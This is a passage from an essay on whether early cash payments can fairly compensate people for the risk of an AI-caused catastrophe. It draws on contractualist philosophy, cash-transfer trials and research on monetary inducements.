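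They also find that adding up money doesn't consistently favour people whom planners can name. Suppose two people each have $100,000 and a 50% chance of dying, and a treatment would cut both risks to 25%. Together they would pay up to $66,667 for it. If everyone knew that the treatment would eliminate one particular person's risk and leave the other's at 50%, the total would fall to $50,000. Knowing who would be affected made the dangerous project look worse, but it also makes this life-saving treatment look less valuable.

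This is a good answer for a planner who wants to maximize total well-being, but it doesn't show that the person who dies has been compensated. Hammitt and Treich note that in their first example, total well-being is highest if the person in greater danger gives all their gains from the project to the safer person, because money does a dead person no good. That transfer is the opposite of compensating the victim, but the result depends on a single-period model in which people enjoy their money only if they survive. It doesn't apply to early payment, because Marta spends her money before the catastrophe. Extinction would also leave no safer person to receive the transfer.

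The puzzle would also disappear if people valued an extra dollar left to heirs as much as one they lived to spend. In *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, the journal version of the paper, Hammitt and Treich add that the compensation people needed would then rise in proportion to the risk, so even certain death would have a finite price. This solution is available for risks from lorries and reservoirs, but not if everyone dies, because no heirs would be left.

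### Early money that saves lives

This section has so far treated money as a source of comfort, which has limited value. For very poor people, money can also keep them alive. The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, mostly in 2015 and 2016, in three instalments over eight months. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) compared villages randomly assigned to receive the money with control villages, using records they collected of over 100,000 births.

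In households where a woman was pregnant while the money was arriving, deaths before age one fell by 48%, or more than 19 per 1,000 births, and deaths before age five fell by 45%. Mothers gave birth in hospital more often and cut their work by about half, or 24 hours a week, around the time of the birth. Deaths fell most in households that got the money after a pregnancy had begun, so a change in who chose to have children can't explain the fall.

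The effect disappeared if a household's last payment came before the final three months of the pregnancy, probably because families had already spent the money. If all the money went to families expecting a baby at the right time, 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 births would mean one death prevented for about every 52 households paid, at a cost of roughly $52,000. That is about 0.5% of the $10 million at which American agencies value a statistical life. Paying everybody would cost much more per life saved, because most households aren't expecting a baby.

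Early money can make up for a later death for the children it saves. Suppose a baby would have died in her first month without the payment, but instead lives until a catastrophe kills her at the age of five. The payment has given her about five more years of life. If she could not have received it without the AI project, she is no worse off than if nobody had built the technology, so the payment meets Nozick's standard for full compensation.

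But most babies would have lived without the money. The Kenyan results imply that about 40 of every 1,000 babies in comparison households died before their first birthday, against about 21 in households that received the money. Suppose babies who survive infancy would normally live to 65, but a catastrophe might kill them at five. Counting only expected years of life, the payment makes up for a catastrophic risk of about 2% to each newborn. If the catastrophe then happens, 19 of the 1,000 have gained about five years each and 960 have lost 60 each. As in Broome's cases, the payment makes up for the risk on average, but nobody has compensated the people who lost years.

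Adults like Marta get no such benefit, so the question is whether saving one person's life can offset another's death. Someone who counts every life equally will say it can, at least in judging the project as a whole. On this view, preventing a death in Kenya is as good as a death elsewhere is bad, and a payment that saves many babies counts strongly in favour of whatever makes it possible.

But saving a stranger's baby doesn't compensate Marta, except to the extent that she is glad the baby lived. A haulier who gives money to a children's hospital hasn't compensated the man his lorry killed, and he could have given the money and also driven more carefully. Similarly, a rich company could send cash to pregnant women without building a dangerous system, so the lives saved count in favour of building the system only if the money depends on it being built.

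It would also be hard to offset the risk by spending the money on saving lives. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Preventing that many deaths at $52,000 each would cost about $4.2 trillion, and a payer would run out of opportunities to save lives at that price long before spending that much. If the catastrophe did happen, it would also kill the people the money had saved.

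### What extinction takes besides each person's own life

The model counts only Marta's own losses. If she has a daughter, the girl's death would be a further loss, and Marta has a stake in it while both of them are alive. A payer could try to include this by asking how much more money Marta would need to accept the same risk for her child. Many parents would refuse to name a figure, and some would think the question indecent. Any sum they did name would compensate the parent for her share of the loss, but not the child, who would lose her own life with little chance to spend any money first.

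Other losses are shared. A village choir goes on after one of its singers dies, and she may value it partly because it was there before her and will outlast her. The same is true of a language, or of a long search for a cure that no single researcher expects to finish. Payments that make up for each singer's own death still leave out the loss of the choir, because the payer calculated each one as if only that singer would die.

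In the 2022 lecture, Broome adds up people's well-being and sets aside any further value the human species may have. He accepts that this may miss some of what is bad about extinction. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anybody, but these people could not receive an early payment, because they would never exist.

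A payer could give some money to groups so they can achieve part of what they hope for sooner. With enough funds, a town that expects to spend twenty years restoring its church might finish in four and hold a few services there before a catastrophe. The people who wanted the church to stand for their grandchildren would still lose most of what they were working for.

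## Whether fairness is judged before or after the outcome

Whether the payer has treated Marta fairly may depend on when we judge it. On the day her payment arrives, she has lost only some of her safety, and the money may be fair compensation for that. If the catastrophe happens five years later, she loses forty years of life, and the same money looks like very little.

Philosophers have argued about this at length within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory that an act must be justifiable to everyone it affects. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and their objections can't be added together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would put a much heavier burden on somebody else. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort.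 Killing him is wrong because he would lose his life, while none of the others would otherwise suffer more than a slight discomfort.

Most acts create only a risk of harm, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh that risk. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's complaint before the outcome and discount it by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing a leg counts one hundredth as much as losing it. Ex post contractualists judge by the outcome they expect. If they can foresee that somebody will lose a leg, they count that person's complaint in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

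Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) discusses cases that raise problems for both views. In one, a hundred labourers are about to till a field with a mine in it, and one of them is sure to hit it. A villager could clear the mine, but she would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the explosion. Each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so ex ante contractualists count each labourer's complaint as only a tenth as strong as the villager's, and they have to say she may leave the mine there. In another case, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. The other has a 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely and otherwise fails, so about a thousand would die. Most parents choosing for one child would probably take the small risk of death. Ex post contractualists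 have to choose the vaccine that paralyses, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

### The farmer under the flight path

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what each version implies about payment. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and loses his left arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. Full compensation for the injury is $500,000. A payer could give that sum to each victim after the injury, or give everyone at risk $0.50 in advance and nothing more. Either scheme would cost about $5 million.

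Before the outcome, an advance payment of $0.50 has the same expected value for each person as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. If the payer raised the advance payment to $1, people who cared only about expected value would prefer it. Ex ante contractualists therefore can't explain why Jeb, who lost an arm, should get more than his fifty cents. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell him that we owe him nothing further. Ex post contractualists can explain why we owe him more, because they count his complaint in full and only a sum close to $500,000 would answer it.

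One of the replies Endörfer considers is that people who can easily help someone badly hurt ought to do so, whatever they paid him earlier. But if that means only stopping the bleeding and driving Jeb to hospital, he still has no artificial arm and no replacement for his lost earnings. The main advantage of ex ante contractualism is that it permits useful activities like flying, which the ex post version seems to forbid. If the duty to help means help worth $500,000, that advantage disappears, because ex post contractualists could then permit flying too.

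Another reply, from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, is that a guarantee of later compensation spares people the fear of being injured and not compensated. Endörfer answers that people live with tiny risks all the time without much fear, and that the payer could add a little to the advance payment to cover any fear they do feel. This answer relies on the risk being tiny, so it would be much less convincing for a 5% chance of death.

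Cautious people might also prefer $500,000 after an injury to fifty cents now. But Endörfer thinks an ordinarily cautious person would accept a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but contractualists can't use this total as a reason to compensate the victims instead, because they may not add up costs across people. If a billion passengers shared the bill, each would pay $100, and none of them would have much to complain about. Paying everyone fifty cents in advance and the victims $500,000 afterwards doesn't help either, since paying everyone $1 in advance has the same expected value.

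These answers do show that it is hard to justify requiring the later payment under the ex ante version. But paying Jeb in advance looks less harsh if he could have bought insurance with the money. At a fair price, his fifty cents would have bought a policy that paid $500,000, though he would have needed to know about the risk and find an insurer.

### When nobody can pay afterwards

The early payments in Marta's case are of the kind Endörfer criticises, because people receive them before anyone knows who will suffer. But his charge of callousness assumes that somebody could give Jeb $500,000 after the accident at little cost to anyone else, and chooses not to. Nobody could pay Marta after an extinction, so a developer who pays only in advance isn't withholding a better payment later.

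The same charge would apply if a catastrophe left survivors. A developer that had spent its whole compensation budget on early payments could hardly tell an injured survivor that she would get nothing beyond a cheque from ten years earlier.

Endörfer ends with cases where compensation after the harm wouldn't be enough. It is wrong to load five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aim it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, however much the shooter pays for any injury. Endörfer says the same of conduct that discriminates against people or threatens their autonomy. Someone could argue that gambling with the lives of people who have had no say belongs in this group. Compensation can also be so expensive that those who would have to pay it could reasonably prefer a ban.

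Death is the hardest case because, Endörfer holds, nobody can compensate a person for being killed. If falling debris killed people like Jeb, ex post contractualists would therefore normally have to forbid the flights. He allows an exception where a practice prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may run red lights if this kills one person but saves two who would otherwise die on the way to hospital. Most flights don't meet this condition. Endörfer accepts that his view is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people's homes unless someone can compensate the people below.

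Early payment doesn't change that verdict. Marta gets her money in time to use it, and Jeb's family couldn't do even that for him, but the previous section gave reasons to think that money can't make up for dying. If her complaint is given full weight, no affordable payment is enough to answer it.

Suikkanen's own theory counts the harm at full size and adds a separate complaint about living under the risk. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in danger. If the gun fires, he can also complain that Jones shot him. An early payment fits the complaint about risk well, because everyone exposed to the danger has it, including people who are never harmed. If the catastrophe then kills people, the complaint about their deaths remains.

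### A risk that everyone shares

Jeb and his neighbours face independent risks, so an accident to one doesn't affect whether the others are hurt. If ten million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that nobody is hurt is about one in 22,000. Endörfer can therefore speak of the victim as someone who will exist, although he can't say who it will be. The danger of extinction is a single risk that everybody shares. Sharing the risk greatly changes what anyone can expect, even if each person's danger and the average number of deaths stay the same.

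| Eight billion people, each with a 5% risk of death | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 400 million | 400 million |
| What will probably happen | Very close to 400 million people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that at least one person dies | Practically 100% | 5% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 5% |

Endörfer wants ex post contractualists to count a harm at full size only if it is foreseeable, which he describes in two ways. In a population of *n* people with equal risks, a harm is foreseeable if each person's risk is roughly 1/*n*. It is also foreseeable if the probability of at least one victim is close to one. He treats these descriptions as equivalent, and both hold for Jeb's neighbours, but they conflict in the case of extinction. A 5% risk of extinction easily meets the first description because it is 400 million times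 larger than one in eight billion, but it doesn't meet the second because there is a 95% chance of no victims.

For deaths that nobody can compensate, Endörfer would require a ban only if the probability that someone will die is reasonably close to one. Below that, ex post contractualists may discount complaints by the improbability of the harm, though he leaves open how they should do it. His test therefore doesn't forbid a 5% risk of extinction, and it wouldn't clearly forbid a 50% risk either. His argument gives contractualists no other test, though he wrote about routine activities with many small, separate risks and may not have meant it to apply to a case like this.

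*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) shows that the difficulty isn't limited to one author's wording. In its example, officials can avert a disaster in a way that makes a man in Florida lose his leg, or in a way that exposes each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million risk of death. The Californian plan has three versions, all with the same risk to each person. In the first, a roulette wheel selects exactly one person to die. In the second, a separate gun points at each Californian, and the chance that at least one fires is 63%. In the third, a gas will almost certainly harm nobody, but has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing them all.

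Every version has an average of one death. Ex post contractualists can reject the wheel, because somebody will die and death is worse than losing a leg. They can't say that somebody will die from the gas, and even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying from it, which is a trivial complaint next to a lost leg. They could reject the gas only by adding up forty million of these complaints, which contractualists refuse to do in other cases. Steuwer concludes that they must permit the gas, and counts this against them because it gives the risk of a first death more weight than the risk of any further death.

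Whether we judge before or after the outcome therefore matters much less for a shared risk. Jeb's complaint is a million times larger afterwards than beforehand. But if everyone lives or dies together, the worst-off person has a 5% chance of death beforehand, just like Marta. Once ex post contractualists discount her complaint, it is the same size as for ex ante contractualists, and a large enough early payment could answer it. In the earlier model without a ceiling on well-being, that payment was $319,000 a year for five years. If the catastrophe happened, everyone would die having received about a twentieth of what they lost, yet no one would have been wronged under either version of contractualism.

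### Whether that result is acceptable

Some philosophers defend treating shared risks more leniently than independent ones. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a donor named Arthur who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI safety research. A hundred million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death from AI, and the research would halve that risk, saving fifty lives on average. If the risks were independent, Arthur could explain to the ten patients that he expected to save about fifty other people. He can't say this if the risk comes from a single catastrophe that would kill everyone, because there is no outcome in which he saves fifty people, and he is almost sure that the research will save nobody. Curran argues that an average matters morally only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen.

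That is a sensible thing to say to ten people who will otherwise die, when the alternative is to remove a tiny risk. It is much harder to accept as a rule for taking large risks with everyone's lives. If enough data centres are built, a roofer will almost certainly fall to his death while working on one. On Endörfer's test, that death could be a reason to forbid an AI project, but a 5% chance of killing the roofer and everyone else would not be. A theory that protects each person from being sacrificed for others shouldn't become more permissive because the danger extends to everyone.

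Contractualists could avoid this by allowing some complaints to add up. Curran describes a test, based on Alex Voorhoeve's work, in which a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person may refuse to suffer the smaller harm to save a stranger from the larger. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He has to cross to help, because his risk of being hit is tiny. But if one in twenty people who crossed that road died, most of us would allow Harry to stay put. A 5% risk of death is therefore serious enough to count even against a certain death, and eight billion complaints of that size together outweigh almost anything.

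Comparing people only one at a time would also give strange results in the other direction. Suppose Karl will die next year unless a new AI system finds a cure. It has an even chance of finding one, which would give him thirty more years. After allowing for a 5% risk of extinction from the launch, he would lose about 14 expected years if the system were banned. Marta, who has forty years left, would lose two expected years if it were launched. If complaints can't be added together, Karl's larger complaint justifies the launch, even though eight billion people bear a risk like Marta's. The danger to everyone else can outweigh his complaint if serious complaints do add up.

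The test works less well for smaller contributions to the danger. If other companies would build similar systems anyway, one developer's launch might raise the risk by only one in a million, and each person's complaint against that developer would again be trivial. Several developers could together create a grave risk without anyone having a serious complaint against any one of them. A rule for the whole industry would avoid this problem, because contractualists judge general principles and can ask what happens if every company follows the same one.

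Curran admits that her result may count against theories that don't allow complaints to be added up, and suggests there may be no theory that both protects the individual in ordinary cases and lets us attend to catastrophic risks. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that contractualists should judge risks after the outcome, but for a risk of extinction they must also decide how to discount before they can conclude much. Requiring a near-certain victim was a way to keep ordinary life possible, since almost everything people do carries some remote risk to somebody. A 5% risk of killing everyone isn't remote and shouldn't be treated as if it were.

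In one of the Californian cases, exactly one person carries a gene that will make a dust cloud fatal to them. Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full, because their fate is already settled and the risk looks small only because we don't know who carries the gene. Marta's fate may be settled too, like the answer in Broome's sealed box. But officials in California know there will be a victim, while nobody knows whether the AI system will have any, so it is hard to count her complaint in full.

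### Paying to justify a risk and paying to repair a wrong

So far the argument has assumed that a good enough payment could make it permissible to put people at risk. Hayenhjelm (2019), in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, denies that payment can do this on its own. She starts from a problem for anyone who believes in rights. If nobody may put others at risk without their consent, people may not even drive to work. Nozick's solution was to permit risky acts if whoever takes them commits beforehand to compensating any harm in full.

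Hayenhjelm replies that compensation puts a wrong right only if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. In her example, a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner a whole collection of seashells shows regret, even though the shells don't cover the cost. She contrasts the child with the members of a university dining club, who wrecked restaurants year after year and whose generous payments for the damage showed only that they could afford to do it again.

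A payment made before any harm can't express regret for it, since the payer still plans to go ahead with the risky activity. An AI company that sends someone money and launches its next model the following month isn't showing regret, however generous the payment. Hayenhjelm grants that such a payment may tempt someone to agree to a risk, but if taking the risk violates people's rights, the payment doesn't justify it. Consent could make the risk permissible, and the money might be why a person consents, but the company has to ask her first.

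Estimating what Marta would accept is not a substitute for asking her. Under the earlier model, an estimated $24,600 a year would leave her as well off, in expectation, with a 1% risk as without it. Hayenhjelm draws an analogy to a voter who has read only one candidate's policies and currently prefers that candidate. Nobody else may cast the voter's ballot on that basis, because she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. Similarly, Marta might want to learn more about the 1% risk, or might refuse for reasons the model leaves out.

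Early payment can still be worthwhile. Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can share out the benefits and burdens of a risk more fairly. Suppose a whole community has agreed to a nuclear power plant, but some people live right beside it. The others can pay them for the extra danger, and should also try not to put the next risky project near the same people. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so the unfairness lies more in the benefits, which go first to developers and their investors. Paying the girl in the Azerbaijani village would reduce that unfairness. The Risk Compensation Principle requires little more, and includes no claim that compensation makes the risk permissible. But AI development has nothing comparable to the community's agreement to the power plant.

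Hayenhjelm also separates the wrong of exposing people to a risk from the wrong of harming them. A developer might launch a system with a 5% risk of extinction when another year of testing would have cut it to 1%. Even if nobody dies, the developer has wronged everyone by exposing them to avoidable danger. It could then apologise, compensate people and change how it works. The early payment wouldn't have compensated them for this wrong, because the developer made it while still planning to take the risk.

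## Whether early payment is an inducement to accept the risk

Hayenhjelm remarks that money may tempt someone to agree to a risk, which raises the objection that early payment is an inducement. Whether early payment can be an inducement depends on what a person gives up by saying no to the risk, and that can differ completely between payments of the same size.

Suppose a quarry owner wants to blast rock near Marta's house, and flying stones could kill her. He might offer her $5,000 in four situations. In the first, the council has allowed the blasting, and he sends a cheque to everyone within range as compensation for a risk already imposed. In the second, the law forbids him to blast near a house until its owner signs an agreement, so the $5,000 is the price of Marta's consent. In the third, he needs someone to work beside the explosives for a week, and he adds $5,000 to the normal wage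 as an inducement to people who would otherwise turn the job down. In the fourth, the council is about to vote on the quarry, and he offers Marta the money as a bribe to withdraw her objection.

| Payment | What happens to the money if she refuses | What happens to the risk if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a risk already imposed | She can still claim it later | It stays the same |
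| Price of consent | The owner keeps it | He may not blast near her |
| Inducement | The owner offers it to somebody else | She avoids it, and somebody else takes it on |
| Bribe to drop opposition | The owner keeps it | It depends on the vote, which her objection may influence |

When an offer is both a price of consent and an inducement, the best way to classify it is by the payer's reason for choosing the sum. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) sorts payments to people who join medical trials in this way. Compensation makes up for their time and trouble, while an incentive is meant only to persuade them. The distinction matters to people who review such payments. In a survey of 610 American research ethics professionals, 97% thought it acceptable to repay healthy volunteers' expenses, but only 58% thought it acceptable to use money to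 motivate them.

If Marta sends back an early payment, the developer still builds the same AI system and she faces the same chance of dying. The payment therefore compensates her for a risk already imposed on her, if it comes without conditions.

### The objection step by step

1. Many people would refuse a serious risk of death from AI if anyone asked them.
2. It is wrong to use money to get people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, at least if they are desperate for the money or it clouds their judgement.
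3. Early payment would get people to accept the risk of an AI catastrophe.
4. So it is wrong to make early payments.

The first premise is plausible. *One SpaceX share per child* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI development is happening too fast, though worries about jobs may explain much of that.

The qualification in the second premise is necessary, because few people object to paying firefighters extra for danger. Al and colleagues describe three ways a payment for joining a trial could go wrong. It could distort people's view of the risks, or lead them to hide an illness that would have excluded them. It could also be so hard to resist that someone who needs the money takes part reluctantly. The second problem has no counterpart in AI, since nobody screens people before exposing them to the risk.

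"Accept" in the third premise can mean two things. A volunteer accepts a risk by taking it on. Nobody can accept the risk of an AI catastrophe in that sense, because people face it whether or not they take the money. But people can also accept a risk by no longer objecting to it, and a payment might well lead them to do that.

### Whether money clouds people's judgement

The best evidence on payment and risk comes from medical research. Medical Xpress (2021) reports on experiments in which Scott Halpern and colleagues offered patients different sums to join two real trials. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking.

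| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking (654 people) | 22% agreed to join | 36% at $200 | 47% at $500 |
| Walking in hospital (642 people) | 45% agreed to join | 48% at $100 | 43% at $300 |

Offering money more than doubled the share of people who joined the smoking trial but made no clear difference to enrollment in the walking trial. Larger payments did not make people in either trial less sensitive to the risks they saw, and did not disproportionately attract poor people. People offered more money spent about as long reading about the risks as people offered less. Brian Hitsman, one of the researchers, warned that both trials tested fairly safe treatments, and that payment might have different effects in a trial of something like a cancer drug.

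In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) looked for bad decisions directly. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Most of them first chose between a video about why they might want to eat the insects and one about why they might not. The higher offer raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81% to 89%. After deciding, the students had to look at the insects, touch them and name the lowest price they would now accept. Judged against those prices, about a fifth of decisions were mistakes at $3 and just under a tenth at $30.

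On a second measure, which allowed for the offer or the video having shifted the students' prices, the higher offer increased both the losses and the gains. Even then, the results never supported allowing the deal at $3 and forbidding it at $30. In a second experiment, 406 people were offered between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100. They often chose badly, but about as often at low pay as at high pay.

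These findings count against the idea that money stops people thinking clearly, though nobody in Ambuehl's experiments was risking their life. They matter less for early payment than they seem to, because Marta's risk is the same whether or not she takes the money. With clear judgement she would take it, and Ambuehl points out that an inducement is undue only if a person with clear judgement would have refused the offer.

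The students' choice of video is more relevant. If Marta's income depended on AI companies, she might prefer to read that their products were safe. Ambuehl shows that even a rational person has a reason to seek encouraging information when the pay is higher, because they would lose more by wrongly turning the offer down. That reason disappears if Marta has already received the money unconditionally, since she has nothing left to decide. It could return if she owned shares and had to choose how to vote on AI regulation.

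### When an offer of money lowers support

Money doesn't always make people more willing to live with a danger. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, studied Swiss communities where the government might put a nuclear waste site. In one survey of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the site, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. In another survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the size of the offer made no difference.

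Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the fall to crowding out, in which a payment weakens people's sense of civic duty. In their model, a resident chooses the level of support *S* that maximizes

*p*(*S*) × (*B* − *C* + *E*) + *D*(*E*, *S*) − *K*(*S*).

The first term is the chance that the site comes, multiplied by its benefits minus its costs plus the compensation *E*. *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty by supporting the site, and *K* is the effort that support takes. Compensation raises the first term, but it can also reduce *D*, because a person who is paid to do her duty may no longer feel that she is doing it. One resident's support hardly changes the chance that the site comes, so a loss of satisfaction can easily outweigh the money.

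An unconditional early payment would change the first term. Marta would receive *E* whether or not the project went ahead, so the payment would give her no financial reason to support AI development, though it could still affect how she felt about AI.

*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 people in the state about the government's plan to store waste at Yucca Mountain. Offering a yearly payment did not significantly reduce their opposition. Their views depended more on how serious they thought the danger to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. The researchers proposed strict federal standards and local control over how the site operated.

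Both studies asked about hypothetical offers for a site that could have gone somewhere else. Many Swiss residents may have felt a duty to take the waste because their country had to put it somewhere. Few people feel a duty to accept a risk of extinction, so an early payment would destroy less goodwill. The Nevada result probably applies better to AI. People who fear for their grandchildren and distrust the payer may take the money and still object. In a poll reported in Popular Information's *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

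### Paying people to stop objecting

Some supporters of company share gifts openly hope to change public opinion. Popular Information quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and friend of Musk, who wants AI companies to give American children "a vested interest in their success" and thinks this would improve AI's image. A Treasury memo says that donors hope families who must hold a company's stock for five years will feel they have a stake in its fate. Trump himself said of a plan to give Americans pieces of AI companies that "they're going to like it better", according to IBTimes UK's *The Billionaire Tax Backfire?*

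An October 2026 editorial in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, suggests that AI's leaders may have worked out that giving people a stake "could co-opt their support". It adds that such gifts have strategic value because they go to everyone. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*, however, thought Musk's gift felt like a publicity stunt. Asked whether it would improve public feeling, he answered "Perhaps".

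The gifts are still not bribes in the strict sense, because a child keeps her share even if her mother campaigns against data centres. Popular Information describes how a company facing local resistance to a data centre could come closer to bribery by giving stock to every child in the area. If the gift depended on approval of the data centre, it would be a bribe.

Politicians promise voters benefits all the time. Paying people to drop their opposition is worse, partly because a person who drops her objection leaves everyone else less protected, and the payer compensates only her. This can make opposition very cheap to buy.

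Suppose a million people could together stop a project that puts each of them at a 1% risk of death. By the earlier estimate for Marta, full compensation would be $24,600 a year each, or $123 billion in total over five years. But suppose each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the project goes ahead. If Marta drops her objection, her risk of death rises by one in 100 million, which is worth ten cents at $10 million per statistical life. If everyone thought only of their own safety, the developer could buy off all million opponents for about $100,000. Most people who protest are also thinking of others, so the real price would be higher, but it could still be far below full compensation even though everyone agreed to the deal.

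The same arithmetic suggests that owning a share gives a voter almost no financial reason to support AI companies. If a pause in AI development would halve the value of a child's two SpaceX shares, the family would lose the price of one share, less than $150, and its vote would have very little chance of deciding whether the pause happens. If the shares change how people vote, it will probably be because people feel grateful to the companies or feel they are on the same side.

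Governments are a more tempting target for inducements, because a few officials can decide a great deal. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, asked what companies would want in exchange for giving up such valuable shares. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *트럼프 “AI 기업 지분 국민에게”···‘AI 배당’ 논쟁 확산* suggests they might want looser regulation, government contracts or tax breaks. If a government relaxed its safety rules in return for shares that it passed on to citizens, the citizens would receive the money and bear more risk without being asked about the exchange.

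### Whether the developer can set a fair price

A payment can be unfair even if it buys nobody's silence, because the developer alone chose the sum. Nozick's distinction between full compensation and market compensation, the price the two sides would have reached if they had negotiated beforehand, helps explain why.

Suppose a developer would pay up to $60,000 a year to expose Marta to a 1% risk, and she would accept no less than $24,600. Any price in between would leave both better off. If the developer pays only full compensation, $24,600, it keeps the whole gain of $35,400. Had they bargained first, she would probably have received some of that gain. An equal split would give her $42,300, but Nozick thinks no accepted theory shows which price is fair. He concludes that the best way to discover what two people would have agreed to is to let them negotiate. This is especially true if the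 act frightens people, because fear looks different afterwards.

None of the company schemes involves negotiation of this kind, and people can't bargain over a payment that the payer is free to cancel. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the law professor Steven Dean explains that Anthropic set up its fund as a company rather than a charitable foundation, so the law doesn't require it to give anything away. He says Anthropic could take all the money back.

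There may be no price that both Marta and the developer would accept. Four quarters of Nvidia's recent profits would come to $33 for each person in the world, far below the $24,600 a year she needs. If the developer can't offer at least her minimum, she would have said no in an honest negotiation, so a cheque for $33 would not be a low price for her agreement.

A deal is easier to imagine for the mother in the Azerbaijani village, who would need only about $492 a year. But she needs money for food, and she would be negotiating with one of the richest companies in the world. She would probably settle close to her minimum, which is low mainly because she is poor. Market compensation reflects each side's existing bargaining power, so even a negotiated price could be unfair to her.

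Billions of people couldn't bargain one at a time, since anyone with a veto could hold out for most of the gain. Workers deal with a similar problem by letting a union negotiate for all of them. A government or an international body could do the same for people at risk from AI, as long as it had the power to refuse. Besides money, it could ask for protections such as longer testing or outside inspectors. The people surveyed in Nevada seemed to care more about safety and trust than about a yearly cheque.

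### Whether the payer treats the payment as a licence

Early payments may also change how the payer behaves. A developer that has compensated people might feel entitled to carry on, or even to take greater risks.

The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten centres over twenty weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week seventeen.

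| Average late collections per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without one | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't decide between them. Parents may have held back at first because they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Or they may have seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse, then felt free to buy as much extra time as they wanted once the centre charged for it. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who stayed late.

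Either explanation could apply to an AI developer. If executives fear that governments might shut them down after a reckless launch, they would take a rule that requires only a payment as a sign that they have less to fear. If employees feel uneasy about endangering strangers, they may feel less uneasy once the company has paid. In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine ended, which suggests that cancelling the payment might not restore the restraint.

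The effect may not be reliable. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked how late they expected to be. People expected to be less late when there was a fine, and the researchers didn't see the change in moral attitudes that the second explanation predicts. People may be poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the surveys don't negate the field experiment. But that experiment covered ten centres in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would make parents punctual.

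Whether a payment discourages risk depends on its form. Parents in Haifa paid again each time they were late, so a higher fine would have given them a stronger reason to hurry. A developer that sends everyone one cheque pays nothing more if it later skips a safety test. A single payment could therefore have the drawbacks of a licence without discouraging risk. The charge on risk described earlier would be better because it would rise if the developer took greater chances. Governments would also have to keep the power to forbid a launch whatever the developer had paid, so that it always faced a possible consequence worse than paying.

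Very small payments might cause a different problem. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels (about three cents) for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. A cheque for a few dollars might likewise lead people to see a moral demand for safety as a commercial exchange on very poor terms.

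### Who pays for withholding the money

One way to avoid inducement would be to pay people very little or nothing. Al and colleagues recommend something like this for medical trials. They accept small incentives to join, but suggest a limit of about €100 until better evidence is available, because larger sums may push reluctant people into taking part.

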